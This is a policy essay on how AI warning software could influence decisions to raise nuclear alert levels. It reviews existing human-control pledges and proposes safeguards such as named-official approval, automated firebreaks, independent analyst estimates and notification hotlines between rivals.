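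On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons came closer to addressing alert decisions when they warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. "Early warning" often means satellites and radars, so the phrase may not include intelligence about a rival's preparations.

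| Text | Decision to use weapons | Warning and advice | Raising readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical" | Not mentioned |
| Bill in Congress, 2023 | Covers autonomous launches | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered if part of a command system | Depends on the definition of a command system |

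### How software could shape a launch decision

Suppose software reports with high confidence that a rival is dispersing its bombers to attack. A duty officer accepts the assessment after a quick look, and officials order American bombers loaded. The rival sees this and readies its missiles. That night a radar wrongly reports a launch, and the president has to decide whether to fire back.

Since a person makes that decision, the United States has kept to the Biden–Xi understanding. But the software has already affected the decision in two ways. The rival's missiles are readier than they would have been without it, which makes the radar report easier to believe. And if warning officers still work as Blair described NORAD, the earlier intelligence counts as one of the two sources they need for high confidence that an attack is under way.

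Under the 2022 wording, the United States has also kept its promise if a duty officer's quick approval counts as "involvement". Ford cites a press report that an operator using Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Ford says he can't tell from outside whether such operators are rubber-stamping the software's choices or simply working better. But 45 seconds would be far too short to judge whether a country is about to start a nuclear war.

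### Do alerts need a promise of their own?

A government could defend promises that cover only launches by pointing out that leaders can call off an alert but not a missile. That is a good reason to deal with launches first, but a weaker reason to ignore alerts, because calling off an alert doesn't undo whatever the rival did in response. Still, the other side clearly raised its own readiness in response to only one of the six alerts compared earlier, so the danger is easy to exaggerate.

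Governments promised to keep launches under human control even though people already controlled them, so the fact that people already order alerts is no reason to leave alerts out. A promise about alerts is easiest to make before anyone has built a system that would break it.

The hardest objection to answer is that alerts vary too much for one rule. If every step needed high-level approval, commanders would waste time or start labeling their alerts as exercises. A workable rule would have to cover only a short list of steps. For the United States, these could be loading bombers and sending extra missile submarines to sea, the two steps suggested earlier for presidential approval. Other countries might list taking warheads out of storage or dispersing mobile missiles.

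Such a rule need not keep AI out of warning. Ford argues that AI advice should be compared with what leaders have now, which in an attack may be a few minutes and a short list of plans. But Ford doubts that machines can manage escalation, which depends on leaders' fears, politics and values. Predicting how a rival will react to an alert depends on the same things, so it makes sense to use software to look for bombers but leave the response to people.

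### What a government could do by itself

The simplest rule would require a named official to approve each step on the list. The author infers this from past alerts. Each order would record who approved it, when and on what evidence. No official could approve a step in advance by tying it to a warning score.

A technical safeguard could support this rule. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed countries to hold talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A government could also install its own firebreaks, for example to stop warning software from sending a recall message to bomber crews.

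The main obstacle to the approval rule is time, so the official would need deputies, and a tired deputy might approve whatever the software recommended. The rule would mainly prevent alerts that nobody had really decided on, not deliberate ones like those of 1969 and 1973.

Disclosure would help the official judge the warning. Shanahan's disclosure proposal concerns nuclear planning, and extending it to alert recommendations is the author's inference. Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations.

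Officials need to know how far the estimate would fall without the software's contribution, so labeling it only "AI-assisted" would not be much use. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, one indicator raised the probability of attack preparations from 5 to 49 percent. If only the software had detected that indicator, and nobody could confirm it, the case for an alert would depend almost entirely on the software being right.

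A model's contribution to an alert decision may be hard to trace. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other networks feed information into them. A model's summary could pass through several agencies before it reached the White House and lose the label identifying it as AI-generated. If nearly every report carried such a label, officials would probably stop noticing it.

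A third safeguard would be a human assessment that doesn't depend on the software. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) says officials should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources. Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and making sure warning systems still work if the AI fails.

The author's own stricter version, suggested earlier, has analysts commit to an estimate before they see the software's. If the analysts put the chance of an attack at 10 percent and the software's estimate was 60 percent, officials would know to ask what explained the difference. The main obstacle is that the software may already have chosen which photographs the analysts saw. A small team could work from unfiltered material instead, but it would cover much less ground and might miss a crucial photograph.

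### What rivals could agree on

Su and colleagues suggest rules for risky military activities involving AI, modeled on the Soviet–American agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. They also propose hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan.

Governments could use such hotlines to notify each other of nuclear exercises and alerts, though this extension is the author's inference. A notice might list the bases involved, the steps crews would take and the date or event that would end them. The rival's analysts and their software could then check the activity they detected against the notice.

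A government can lie in a notice, as the Soviet Union did when it announced exercises in 1968, so software that automatically dismissed any announced movement would be easy to fool. Governments also sometimes want an alert to alarm or puzzle the other side, as Nixon did in 1969, and explaining it would defeat the purpose. Notice would probably work best for routine exercises, where neither side has much to hide and each can build a record of telling the truth. In a crisis, the two sides might not talk at all. India and Pakistan left their military hotline unused in 2001–02.

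Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, proposes talks among all nuclear-armed countries on AI in their military systems, especially nuclear ones, and wants them all to join the Biden–Xi understanding. If they could not agree on a joint statement, each could make its own. Su and colleagues propose that governments first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing, then work out how those features could affect each part of nuclear command. A UN study could collect governments' views.

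Talks like these would be a natural place to discuss nuclear alerts, but there are serious obstacles. The governments distrust each other, their technology is at different stages, and the existing forum for the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty excludes the other four nuclear-armed states. In September 2026 Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to start talks on nuclear risks and AI at a summit planned for that month.

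Secrecy is a further problem, because a government that explains how its warning software works also helps its rivals fool that software. But it could promise human approval for every step on its list without revealing anything about the software. Other countries couldn't check that promise, but they can't check existing promises about launch decisions either.
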